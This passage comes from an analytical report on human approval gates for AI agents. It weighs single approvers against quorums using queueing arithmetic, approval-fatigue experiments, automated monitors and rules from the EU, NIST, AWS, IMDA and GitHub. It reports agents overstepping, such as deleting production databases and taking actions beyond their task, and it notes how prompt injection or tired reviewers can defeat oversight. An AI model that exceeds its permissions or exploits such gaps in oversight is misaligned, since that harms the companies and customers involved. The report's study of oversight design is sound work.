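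T also rises with the workload. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random, an engineer who can review six requests an hour and receives two finishes each one in an average of 15 minutes, including its time in her queue. If a two-person rule doubles her share to four an hour, the average rises to 30 minutes, and the company waits for two people who are both slower than before.

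### Whether enough people answer

Some approvers will be on a plane or asleep. Suppose each person has a 70% chance of being reachable before the deadline, independently of the others, and everyone reachable approves:

| Arrangement | Average wait | Chance of enough approvals in time |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 12 minutes | 99.8% |
| Two of five | 27 minutes | 96.9% |
| Three of five | 47 minutes | 83.7% |
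| Two of three | 50 minutes | 78.4% |
| Three named people, asked at once | 110 minutes | 34.3% |
| Three named people, in order | 180 minutes | 34.3% |

The two columns come from separate calculations, because the waiting times assume that everyone eventually answers. They are linked by the 70% chance, in the waiting model, that a person answers within 72 minutes. The chain's 34.3% chance of finishing assumes that each of its three members gets a full 72 minutes. If one 72-minute deadline covers the whole chain, that chance falls to 12%.

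When a gate fails closed, it wrongly refuses every harmless request that runs out of time. Of the 9,900 harmless requests in the earlier example, about 24 would time out at a single gate with five approvers, about 305 at a 2-of-5 quorum, and about 6,500 in a chain of three named people, far more than the approvers would refuse by mistake.

Absences are rarely independent, since colleagues share holidays and time zones. Suppose nobody can be reached 10% of the time, and each person is still reachable 70% of the time overall. A single gate with five approvers then succeeds 90% of the time and a 2-of-5 quorum 89%, so requiring a second person lowers availability by only about one percentage point. The chain's success rate rises to 42%, because its members are more often available at the same time. A company whose five engineers all work in London would improve availability more by adding an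 approver in Sydney than by adding a sixth in London.

### Overrides and stand-ins

If an arrangement fails to approve two-thirds of harmless requests, people will soon ask for stand-in approvers or for an emergency override that lets someone skip the missing approvals.

Even a single gate creates pressure to bypass it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either run the coding agent in a mode that skips approvals or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approvals. These users could switch off their own prompts, but engineers who can't switch off their company's gate are more likely to press whoever can grant exceptions.

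If one person can override the 2-of-5 rule when a quorum fails to answer, about 3% of requests go through a single gate. A dishonest engineer can make sure a particular request is among them by submitting it at three in the morning, letting it expire and then using the override. The rule therefore protects against a dishonest approver only to the extent that the override is limited.

An override is easiest to justify when the action prevents harm and can be reversed, such as disconnecting a server that is under attack. Wiping the server can usually wait for a second person. The gate should alert the other approvers as soon as anyone uses the override, and somebody who didn't use it should review each case the next day. If people use the override every week, the company probably requires more approvals than its staff can supply.

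Adding stand-ins is less drastic. If two people can answer at each stage of a three-stage chain, the chain finishes 75% of the time instead of 34%, and with three at each stage it finishes 92% of the time. This works only if each stand-in can do the check for their stage.

Adding approvers to a quorum without a veto also weakens it. Going from 2-of-3 to 2-of-5 raises the completion rate from 78% to 97%, but in the earlier example, where everyone answers if needed, it also raises the share of bad actions that pass from 10% to 26%. A rota that keeps three approvers on duty at a time, chosen from a longer list, avoids some of this because a requester can't try all five.

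### What repeated requests do to attention

A two-person rule at least doubles the number of reviews for each action that goes ahead. If the same five engineers do all the reviews, each sees about twice as many requests. This can lead to approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows when people have to answer too many requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and the August post gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic concludes that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

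The approval rate is weak evidence on its own. In the earlier example, an approver who stops 80% of bad actions still approves 94% of all requests because 99% of them are harmless. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. They may read plans more closely, but they also reject plans when they would rather do the job another way.

The same post describes a more informative experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study but didn't tell them what it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

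These testers had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to justify a product that replaces most approvals. The post also doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Professional engineers guarding a production database should do better than 13.6%, though nobody has shown by how much.

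Still, a drop like this would badly weaken a two-person rule. If two tired approvers each catch 5% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 9.75%, while one fresh approver catches 17%. If requiring a second approval tires both people out, the company would do better to split the requests between them and have each request checked once.

### Approving every action, or only some

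Asking less often is the obvious remedy, and Yan's August 2026 study also tested two ways of doing so. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks.

Participants in one group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance. It let eight through and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants in the third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

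| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved everything, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. The gap with automated review was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the necessary actions through and reported feeling in control.

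Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so the rules mostly postponed the decision. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were then asked about, while people who had to decide on everything approved 40% of the same seven actions. Yan can't say why, because the experiment changed several things at once. People in the rules group were also prompted only about the actions they had chosen to be asked about.

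Automated review is the closer test of whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. It cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and people spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8. But they approved 46% of the excessive actions, no better than the 40% among people who saw every prompt. The time per prompt may have risen only because the easy prompts were gone.

Eighteen prompts in about two minutes are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the shorter list had little fatigue to reduce. Some of the excessive actions were also hardly dangerous. For example, most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. A shorter list might still help someone facing hundreds of requests a week, but the study suggests that it won't make people careful by itself.

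Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone because it had too few people. Among the 94 people from the random stage, the gap between the rules group and those who approved everything was 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

### What reviewers cost

Reviewers can cost more than the AI they supervise. In *Where AI agents pay off*, McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a banking agent that handles customer service, while language model fees make up 20% to 25%. McKinsey published no method for these estimates, and model fees are far higher for agents that write code.

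If all of that oversight consisted of single approvals, requiring two would raise the agent's variable cost by 70% to 75%, and halving the actions held for approval would cut that cost by 35% or slightly more. The real changes would be smaller because oversight includes other work too. McKinsey expects risk and business experts to review only 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. It also advises companies to reduce the number of exceptions that need a person.

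At a large enough scale, people cannot approve every action. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions in August. At eight seconds each, approving those decisions would take about 2.2 million hours, which is a month's work for some 14,000 people, or 28,000 if two people had to approve each decision.

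Anthropic passes every action through an automated monitor before it runs. The monitor blocked one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. Reviewing each of those for ten minutes would require about 22 full-time people, or 44 with a second reviewer. A separate system reads records of the agents' past actions and sends about 50 cases a week to people. Having two people read each case would take little extra time.

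Going by these numbers, the choice of which actions to hold for approval seems to affect delay and reviewers' time far more than the choice between one approver and two. It also shifts the risk, because when a billion decisions are reduced to 50 cases a week, people depend on whatever selected those cases.

### Whether human approval works at all

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, thinks companies put too much faith in human approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his interview with The Register, in which he said that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compared them to hospital nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

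Normalisation of deviance happens when people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working. A second approver is a weak defence against it, because both approvers see the same run of harmless requests and come to see the shortcut as safe.

Amazon's alternative is to make the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, and to record each action as taken by the agent on that person's behalf. It also restricts agents through fixed bans on destructive actions, a ceiling on each agent's permissions and narrower permissions for each task. Making someone responsible would not by itself have prevented the deletion of `orders_old`, only identified whom to contact about the missing invoices, but a ban on deleting production tables would have stopped it however tired the engineers were.

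Brandwine's description of the decline fits the testers' results, but it is an argument only against frequent approvals. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon itself went back to human review in one area after a series of incidents, adding reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki.

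The usual way to reduce delay and reviewers' work is to hold fewer actions for approval and save people's attention for the ones that matter. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB makes this case for banks in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He would ask a person about a large transfer to a new recipient, but not about an agent assembling documents within tight permissions. He says the decision to involve someone should depend on the effect on customers, the money at stake, the uncertainty and whether the action can be reversed.

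This seems right, and holding only risky actions also makes each review more worthwhile. But Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Fixing the rest would require better information on the approval page and approvers who know the system.

A filter can lose most of its value if a tired person can overrule it. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and the testers blocked six that it missed. If either could stop a command, 943 would have been stopped. If the reviewer had instead flagged commands for the testers to decide on, only the 137 that both caught would have been stopped, though the testers might have looked harder at a command with a warning on it.

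Anthropic's software mostly avoids this by sending the refusal back to the agent, which must find another way to do the task. The software asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the `orders_old` deletion, for example, the automated reviewer could miss the effect on the monthly invoices, because it judges a command from the user's messages and the agent's actions, which might not mention them.

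A filter's misses are harder to see than an approver's, because nobody is asked about the actions it allows. In a test on 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, an earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer let 17% through. If one allowed action in 10,000 is bad and people check a random sample of 300, there is a 97% chance that the sample contains no bad actions. Running known bad commands through the filter would reveal its weaknesses much sooner.

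## Where rules and organisations require a second person

A company can usually weigh these costs and decide how many approvals to require, but for some decisions a law or security standard requires two people. Other texts that appear to set the number are only advice or leave the choice to the company.

### The EU rule on matching faces

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, covers remote biometric identification. This means working out who somebody is from a distance, typically by comparing a face on camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

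Suppose a stadium uses an agent that watches the entrance cameras and cancels the ticket of anyone who matches a list of banned fans. Under Article 14(5), the agent has to wait until two trained people have each checked the match and confirmed who the person is. Article 14(5) doesn't require two people to decide whether to then cancel the ticket or send a steward to talk to the fan.

Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), gives the reason for the rule. A wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, so the second check is there mainly to catch honest mistakes. The recital allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, so the guard running the stadium's cameras can be one of them if somebody else also confirms the match.

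The word "separately" probably rules out one guard signing for both. It's less clear whether the second guard may see the first one's verdict. The experiments on checking in pairs suggest hiding it, but even then the second check won't help much if both guards are looking at the same blurred picture. Footage from another camera might help more than a third guard.

The paragraph also does not cover disagreement. If the stadium asks three guards to check a match and two confirm it, the stadium seems to have met the requirement even though the third objects. In effect, the law sets a quorum of two without a veto, so the stadium would have to add a veto itself if it wanted one.

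Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt, but only where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The best argument for the exception is probably speed, since police following a suspect through a station could lose them while waiting for a second officer.

The rule doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to remote biometric identification because it is in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

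The rest of Article 14 applies to all high-risk systems and sets no number of overseers. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

A single gate could satisfy these requirements. Some systems might not need an approval gate, because someone who monitors a system and can stop it is also overseeing it. An agent that tidies up a shop's database probably isn't a high-risk system, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the deletion of `orders_old`. It would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, since Annex III includes recruitment.

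### Two people against insiders

A US security standard comes much closer to the database example. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, as part of its duties under a federal information security law. The catalogue's dual authorization entry, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve a command before it runs.

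NIST's AC-3(2) entry requires two approvers and leaves a blank where each organisation lists the privileged commands or other actions that need them. If a federal agency adopts the entry and lists table deletions, deleting `orders_old` needs two approvers. If it lists only changes to user accounts, the entry requires no approval for that deletion. A private company has to follow the entry only if a contract or its own policy requires it.

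The current explanatory text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, states that the purpose is to reduce the risk from insider threats, and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. Suppose two of the five database engineers have agreed to approve each other's harmful requests. If the gate picks two engineers at random for each request, it will pick that pair only one time in ten.

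Rotation is much less effective if the pair can keep submitting requests. Over ten requests, the chance that the gate picks both of them together at least once is 65%. The gate therefore also needs a limit on repeated requests, though honest colleagues would see most of the failed attempts and might report them.

Insiders at AI laboratories could steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that its security controls included two-party authorization for access to model weights. This control is closer to AC-3(2) than to a gate on an agent, because it guards against theft rather than a model's mistakes.

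In the same entry, NIST also warns organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people when public and environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Under an older wording, which the security company Tenable lists, organisations "do not require" dual authorization in such cases. The newer wording seems better, because a blanket exemption gives a dishonest insider a reason to call everything an emergency.

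Suppose an agent at a water treatment plant detects a chemical leak and proposes to close a valve. In the earlier model of response times, requiring a second approval from a group of five adds 15 minutes on average, which could be far too long. The plant could let one operator approve closing the valve but require two to approve reopening it, when there is usually more time.

NIST has a separate entry for audit records, the logs that show who did what. According to Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, the entry requires two people to approve moving or deleting records the organisation specifies. Without this protection, an engineer who wrongly approved a deletion could also delete the evidence. An agent might delete the log by accident, because it can look like a large, unused table. Even a company that uses single gates for everything else has a good reason to require two approvals for deleting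 the log.

### Guidance that leaves the number open

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS's recommendation to customers on AI agents, sorts actions by risk. An agent can read data without approval. A low-risk change to data needs one reviewer. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean one reviewer, several reviewers or out-of-band approval, depending on the customer's own risk policy.

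Out-of-band approval means confirming the action through a separate channel, such as an app on the reviewer's phone. Someone who has broken into the reviewer's laptop can't approve the request without also having the phone. This protects against a stolen login without taking up a second person's time, but not against a dishonest reviewer.

The company could therefore send the deletion of `orders_old` to one approver and still follow the advice. AWS doesn't explain how one-reviewer approval should be stricter for a deletion than for a small change. The company might reasonably require a more experienced engineer, or a check of which jobs read from the table.

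AWS is much firmer about what should decide the level of risk. It wants software with fixed rules to make the final decision, rather than a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the request. Otherwise, an attacker could hide text in a document that persuades the model to label a deletion as low-risk. If deletions normally need two approvers, this would remove one of them without the attacker having to deceive either.

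The rules can also depend on circumstances such as the time of day, the request's source and how often similar requests arrive. For example, a gate could require one approval for a deletion that engineers planned last week, but two for the fifth deletion in an hour.

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* treats changes to the agent itself separately. Minor changes to an agent's instructions need only automated tests. Connecting a new tool also needs a colleague's review. Giving the agent more autonomy, replacing its model or changing its guardrails needs approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner.

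AWS doesn't specify how many people must approve a deletion, but it asks for several when a customer loosens the limits on an agent. This makes sense because a wrongly approved deletion might destroy one table, while too much autonomy affects everything the agent does afterwards. Changing the deletion gate from two approvers to one would presumably count as changing a guardrail. If one administrator could make that change alone, the gate would still protect against other dishonest employees, but not against that administrator.

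Singapore's guidance is also voluntary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), collects good practice for organisations that use agents. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else users choose to check. It gives permanently deleting data as an example of an irreversible action, so deleting `orders_old` clearly requires an approval gate under this guidance.

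The framework's section on human oversight doesn't specify how many people should approve an action. Most of its suggestions would make one person's check more careful. For instance, an approver might have to write a justification before deciding on a high-risk action, and the organisation should make sure approvers have the expertise to judge what the agent proposes. Like Schrock, IMDA recommends tracking refusal rates and response times. If approvers are unreachable, the gate should fail closed.

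Written justifications could also make a quorum more useful. If Asha and Ben each have to explain, before seeing the other's answer, why the table is safe to delete, the company can tell whether they checked different evidence. If both notes repeat the agent's explanation, the company probably got only one check.

AWS advises giving reviewers the agent's chain of reasoning along with the proposed action and its possible consequences, but IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

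On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published a more technical proposal called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so a bank that ignores it is not breaking a rule.

SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent and the systems it acts on. As Fintech News Singapore describes it, the software checks the agent's identity and authority, the institution's controls and the level of risk. It then allows the action, allows it but flags it for monitoring, rejects it, or sends it for human review. Neither account mentions how many people should do that review. A bank that already requires two employees to approve large payments could presumably apply the same rule when an agent proposes one.

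### Who can approve code that an agent wrote

GitHub requires a second person to approve some of the code its Copilot agent writes. The agent can submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the main code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked for the change doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it.

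Suppose Asha asks Copilot to rewrite the script that produces the monthly invoices, and the project requires one approval. She can read the result and click "approve", but the change stays blocked until someone else, such as Ben, approves it too. Under an earlier version of GitHub's documentation, she couldn't approve it at all. In both versions, GitHub treats her more like an author of the change than an independent reviewer.

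This closes the gap in Schrock's draft and in Django Workflow Kit that lets requesters approve their own requests. It is still a single gate, because one decision by Ben is enough. But if Asha reads the code carefully before asking Ben for a review, two people will have checked it.

The protection depends on the project's settings. If a project doesn't require approvals, Asha can merge Copilot's change without Ben. The automated jobs that run when someone changes the code have a separate gate, and these jobs may have access to passwords and keys. By default, they don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button, but a project can turn this off.

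A newer GitHub feature could remove the second person again. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's review count as a required approval (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in preview and off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Like a person's approval, Copilot's lapses if someone adds code afterwards.

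A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub's September announcement doesn't specify whether Copilot's approval can count on a change that Copilot wrote. If it can, Asha might be the only person who sees the new invoicing script before it is merged into the main code, and nothing would force her to read it.

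A project that turns the feature on should test this with a harmless change first. Until the answer is clear, it would be sensible to exclude files that control payments, permissions or live databases. In the study of 28 language models, a model that voted repeatedly tended to repeat its own mistakes. Copilot's reviewer may use a different model from its coding agent, but the project still shouldn't assume that their errors are independent.

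### What Amazon did after its outages

News reports have described Amazon as adding a second person for AI-assisted work, but Amazon disputes much of this. There were two separate episodes.

In December 2025, an AWS service that shows customers their cloud costs was interrupted. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In a statement that TechTarget dates to 20 February 2026, Amazon instead blamed misconfigured access rights and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It still introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems.

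The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. It also quotes a spokesperson who said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. So Kiro already offered a single gate, and Amazon's remedy was to involve another person.

Reviewing access is different from reviewing actions. If a colleague approves an engineer's access to the production database in the morning, the engineer's agent could still delete `orders_old` in the afternoon without the colleague seeing the command. But one access review can cover a whole day's work. The review is most useful if the colleague also narrows the access, for instance by removing permission to delete tables.

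Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early 2026, one lasting nearly six hours. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

Wharton's description of added senior reviews is disputed, because Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

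Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its reviews in some form. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report based on internal documents, describes a 90-day programme covering 335 critical systems, under which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them.

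These accounts could all be partly right. A rule covering every change to 335 systems isn't specific to engineers who use AI, even if AI-assisted mistakes were one reason for it. That would fit Amazon's denial, but it wouldn't explain why the briefing note, as reported, mentioned AI-assisted changes. Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of its own tools, and the internal documents aren't public. Amazon probably required more review for critical systems, but it's uncertain whether it ever had a separate rule for AI.

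Another company would find it easier to enforce a rule based on which system a change affects than one based on whether AI was involved. An engineer may use an AI tool for a small part of a change and not mention it, but everyone can tell whether the change affects the checkout page.

### Who sets the number, and why

The texts differ in how much they leave to the organisation using the agent, which the AI Act calls the deployer:

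| Rule or guidance | Force | Who sets the number of people |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Binding from 2 December 2027 | The law: at least two |
| AI Act, rest of Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems from the postponed dates | Left open |
| NIST, dual authorization | Applies where an organisation adopts it | The standard: two, for commands the organisation chooses |
| AWS, risky agent actions | Advice | The customer |
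| AWS, major changes to an agent | Advice | AWS: several, including two named roles |
| IMDA, section on human oversight | Advice | Left open |
| GitHub, changes written by Copilot | Built into the product | The customer, but the requester's approval doesn't count |

Only Article 14(5) and the NIST entry require at least two people for particular decisions or commands and can also bind an organisation. Neither was written with agents' mistakes in mind. The earlier arithmetic best supports NIST's reason for requiring two people, because a second approver stops a far larger share of a dishonest colleague's attempts than of an honest colleague's mistakes.

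The EU rule is harder to justify on that arithmetic alone, since its purpose is to catch honest mistakes. But whether there is a match is a narrow question that two trained people can answer by comparing images. The harm also falls on someone who has no say in the process and may not be able to correct the mistake in time. Both conditions help decide whether an agent's action deserves a second check. A wrongly deleted table mostly hurts the company that chose the approval rule, unless customers depend on the table's records.

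GitHub's rule addresses a different problem. The person who gave an agent its task may be too close to the work to judge it, so the rule changes who may approve the work, without necessarily requiring more approvals.

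## When one gate is enough for a first version

For most agent actions, no law sets the number of approvers, so a company building its first approval gate has to choose one. The argument for starting with a single gate has four premises:

1. Going from no human decision to one prevents more harm than going from one to two.
2. A single gate has fewer states than a quorum or a chain, so developers have fewer chances to get it wrong.
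3. Running a single gate shows which actions cause trouble.
4. The company can add more approvers later.

### Testing the premises

The first approver usually stops more bad actions than the second. In the running example, where each approver lets through 20% of bad actions (a q of 0.20), the first stops 80 of every 100 and a second, independent one stops another 16. The gap narrows as approvers get worse. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a first approver like them would stop about 14 of every 100 and a second would stop about 12 more.

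The premise fails for dishonest approvers, whose harmful approvals only a second person can stop.

A single gate is simpler because the software has to handle only one situation while a request waits, in which nobody has answered yet. A 2-of-5 quorum has six, because either nobody has approved or any one of the five people has, and a 3-of-5 quorum has 16. In each, the list of approvers might change or the deadline might pass. Software can treat most of these situations alike, but developers still have more to test. Schrock's design for ordered chains, for example, let approvals run backwards until the September version.

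Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper can be cited in favour of either a single gate or a second approver. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarises it as recommending both that a design be kept as small and simple as possible, which favours a single gate, and separation of privilege, which favours a second approver.

A simple gate can still be unsound, for instance if the agent can reach the action without passing through it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the path an agent took before running an irreversible action. The researchers tested one part of it on 999 artificial workflow plans they had written themselves, some with a missing gate, the wrong kind of gate or a gate on only some of the paths. The software judged all 999 correctly. Because the plans were artificial, the result is weak evidence about real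 systems, but a company could plant the same faults to test its own gate.

The premise about learning is weaker than it looks. Out of 1,000 requests, ten of them bad, the approver in the running example refuses eight bad ones and about 50 good ones. Most of the refusals are mistakes, and the two bad actions that were approved look like the 940 or so good ones until something breaks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. This is risky because the log looks the same whether the actions are harmless or the approver is careless.

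Detailed records are more useful. Bindschaedler and colleagues used records of 236,532 human-reviewed machine translations to calculate what would have happened if software had skipped some of the reviews. One rule, for short passages on low-risk subjects, would have skipped an extra 8% of reviews, but the original reviewers had decided differently in roughly 63% of those cases. The records made it possible to trace these disagreements to the rule. Reviewers could only approve or edit, so a disagreement might be no more than a reworded phrase. Still, the rule had sounded sensible, and a log of approvals alone would not have revealed the problem.

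### How ShoreGuard added a quorum

ShoreGuard, a control panel for AI agents that run in sandboxes (closed-off environments with restricted network access), supports the idea that more approvers can be added later. When an agent tries to reach a blocked address, the sandbox software drafts a rule that would allow it. According to ShoreGuard's *Approval Flow*, a person can then approve, reject or edit the rule. An approved rule becomes part of the sandbox's policy, so one decision can let through many later requests. ShoreGuard has an undo button, but removing the rule can't bring back data the agent has already sent.

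ShoreGuard's *Approval Workflows (Quorum)* describes an extension of this basic flow. It accepts a single voter for a one-person team, but advises larger teams to require several sign-offs for production changes and to plan for a voter being unavailable. An administrator lists the voters for each sandbox and sets a threshold of at least two votes. In one example, two of three people must approve. Nobody can vote twice, and one rejection ends the request. Administrators can still approve everything at once in an emergency.

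The administrator can also set an escalation deadline, which is 30 minutes in the example. If the quorum is incomplete by then, ShoreGuard alerts someone on call, but only when the next vote comes in, because no timer runs in the background. If Asha approves after five minutes and nobody else votes, the deadline passes without an alert. If Ben approves an hour later, his vote both triggers the alert and completes the quorum, so the person on call learns of the delay just as it ends. The developers chose this design for simplicity and expect the on-call team to notice the first vote. A company that relies on the deadline should add its own timer.

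ShoreGuard offers no data for its advice, and team size is only a rough guide. Someone working alone has no colleague to ask and no dishonest one to guard against, but may still run an agent that can empty the company's bank account. A team of ten doesn't need two approvers for a change it can easily undo. Even the software company GitLab uses a single gate for some access to its production systems. According to GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow*, one manager usually decides on a request for read-only access, and any available engineering manager can step in. Read-only access doesn't allow anyone to delete a table, though it can still expose customers' data.

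### What a second approver has to prevent

The earlier break-even formula gives rough thresholds in dollars. Suppose that a review costs $5 and a wrong refusal $20, and that each approver passes 95% of good actions and 20% of bad ones:

| Change | Share of requests that are bad | Correlation between errors | Worthwhile if a bad action does more harm than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate to one approver | 1% | – | $750 |
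| One approver to two | 1% | 0 | $3,500 |
| One approver to two | 1% | 0.5 | $6,500 |
| One approver to two | 0.1% | 0 | $35,600 |
| One approver to two | 10% | 0 | $330 |

The share of bad requests matters most, and a company with a new agent can only guess at it. When one request in 1,000 is bad, the second approver reviews more than 5,900 requests for each bad action stopped. The thresholds cover only honest mistakes and leave out the effects of delay.

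### The case for starting with two

The last row of the table counts against starting with one approver. A new agent may have vague instructions and overly wide permissions, and its approvers have not yet learned which mistakes it tends to make. Bad requests are probably most common in the first weeks, so a second approver is easiest to justify then. On this view, a company should begin with two approvers and drop to one after the agent has proved reliable.

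Provisional designs also tend to stay. Programmers sometimes admit in a comment that a piece of code is a stopgap, which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) found that in software built on language models, this debt had a median lifespan of 553 days and developers had removed 49.1% of it. They removed the first such debt in a file less than 5% of the time.

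*Wait For It* (2019) cites a more encouraging 2017 study by da Silva Maldonado and colleagues, in which developers removed most of these stopgaps, with median lifespans of 18 to 172 days. Neither study looked at approval rules, and changing the number of approvals in a settings file is much easier than rewriting code. But if the developers have built that number into the code, a single gate could easily stay in place longer than they planned.

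The most serious objection to a single approver is that one account can authorise any action the gate holds for approval. Teleport recommends requiring two approvals for a database administrator's role so that one successful phishing attack can't compromise the system. A company can't wait for evidence before guarding against this, because it can't predict a stolen login from a log of honest mistakes.

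Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that someone misuses an approver's account, and that the worst action behind the gate would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, and a second approver who stops 80% of attempts saves $8,000 of it. At the prices above, a second approver costs about $5.65 per request in reviews and wrong refusals, so the saving would cover about 1,400 requests a year. At a gate that holds 50 requests a year, the second approver costs less than $300 a year.

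These are good reasons not to rely on a single gate for dangerous actions. They don't justify a quorum for everything, because a company can also make a new agent safer by limiting what it can do. If the company is unsure about a type of action, it could require two approvals for the first 200 requests and then check how often the approvers disagreed.

### Conditions for relying on one approver

A single gate is enough for a first version if all of these conditions hold:

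- The company can undo the action before it does serious harm, or a cap keeps the total loss small.
- The company trusts its approvers and protects their logins.
- The gate runs exactly the action that the approver saw, and the agent has no other way to perform it.
- The log records who decided, when, and on what evidence.
- No law, contract or company policy requires a second person.

One approver is not enough when an action is irreversible and could cost more than the threshold, or when an insider or a thief could gain a lot from it. A second approver is also needed whenever the law requires one, as the EU's two-person rule for matching faces does, even if the potential cost is below the threshold.

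Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how soon someone notices the mistake. Railway's 48-hour undo period would have helped PocketOS, where the outage was obvious. It might not save the invoicing job, which reads from `orders_old` only once a month. If the agent deletes the table on the third, the undo period ends weeks before the invoices fail.

A company should also test recovery before relying on it. In the PocketOS case, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, the founder's first exchanges with the provider suggested that neither the database nor its backups could be recovered. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

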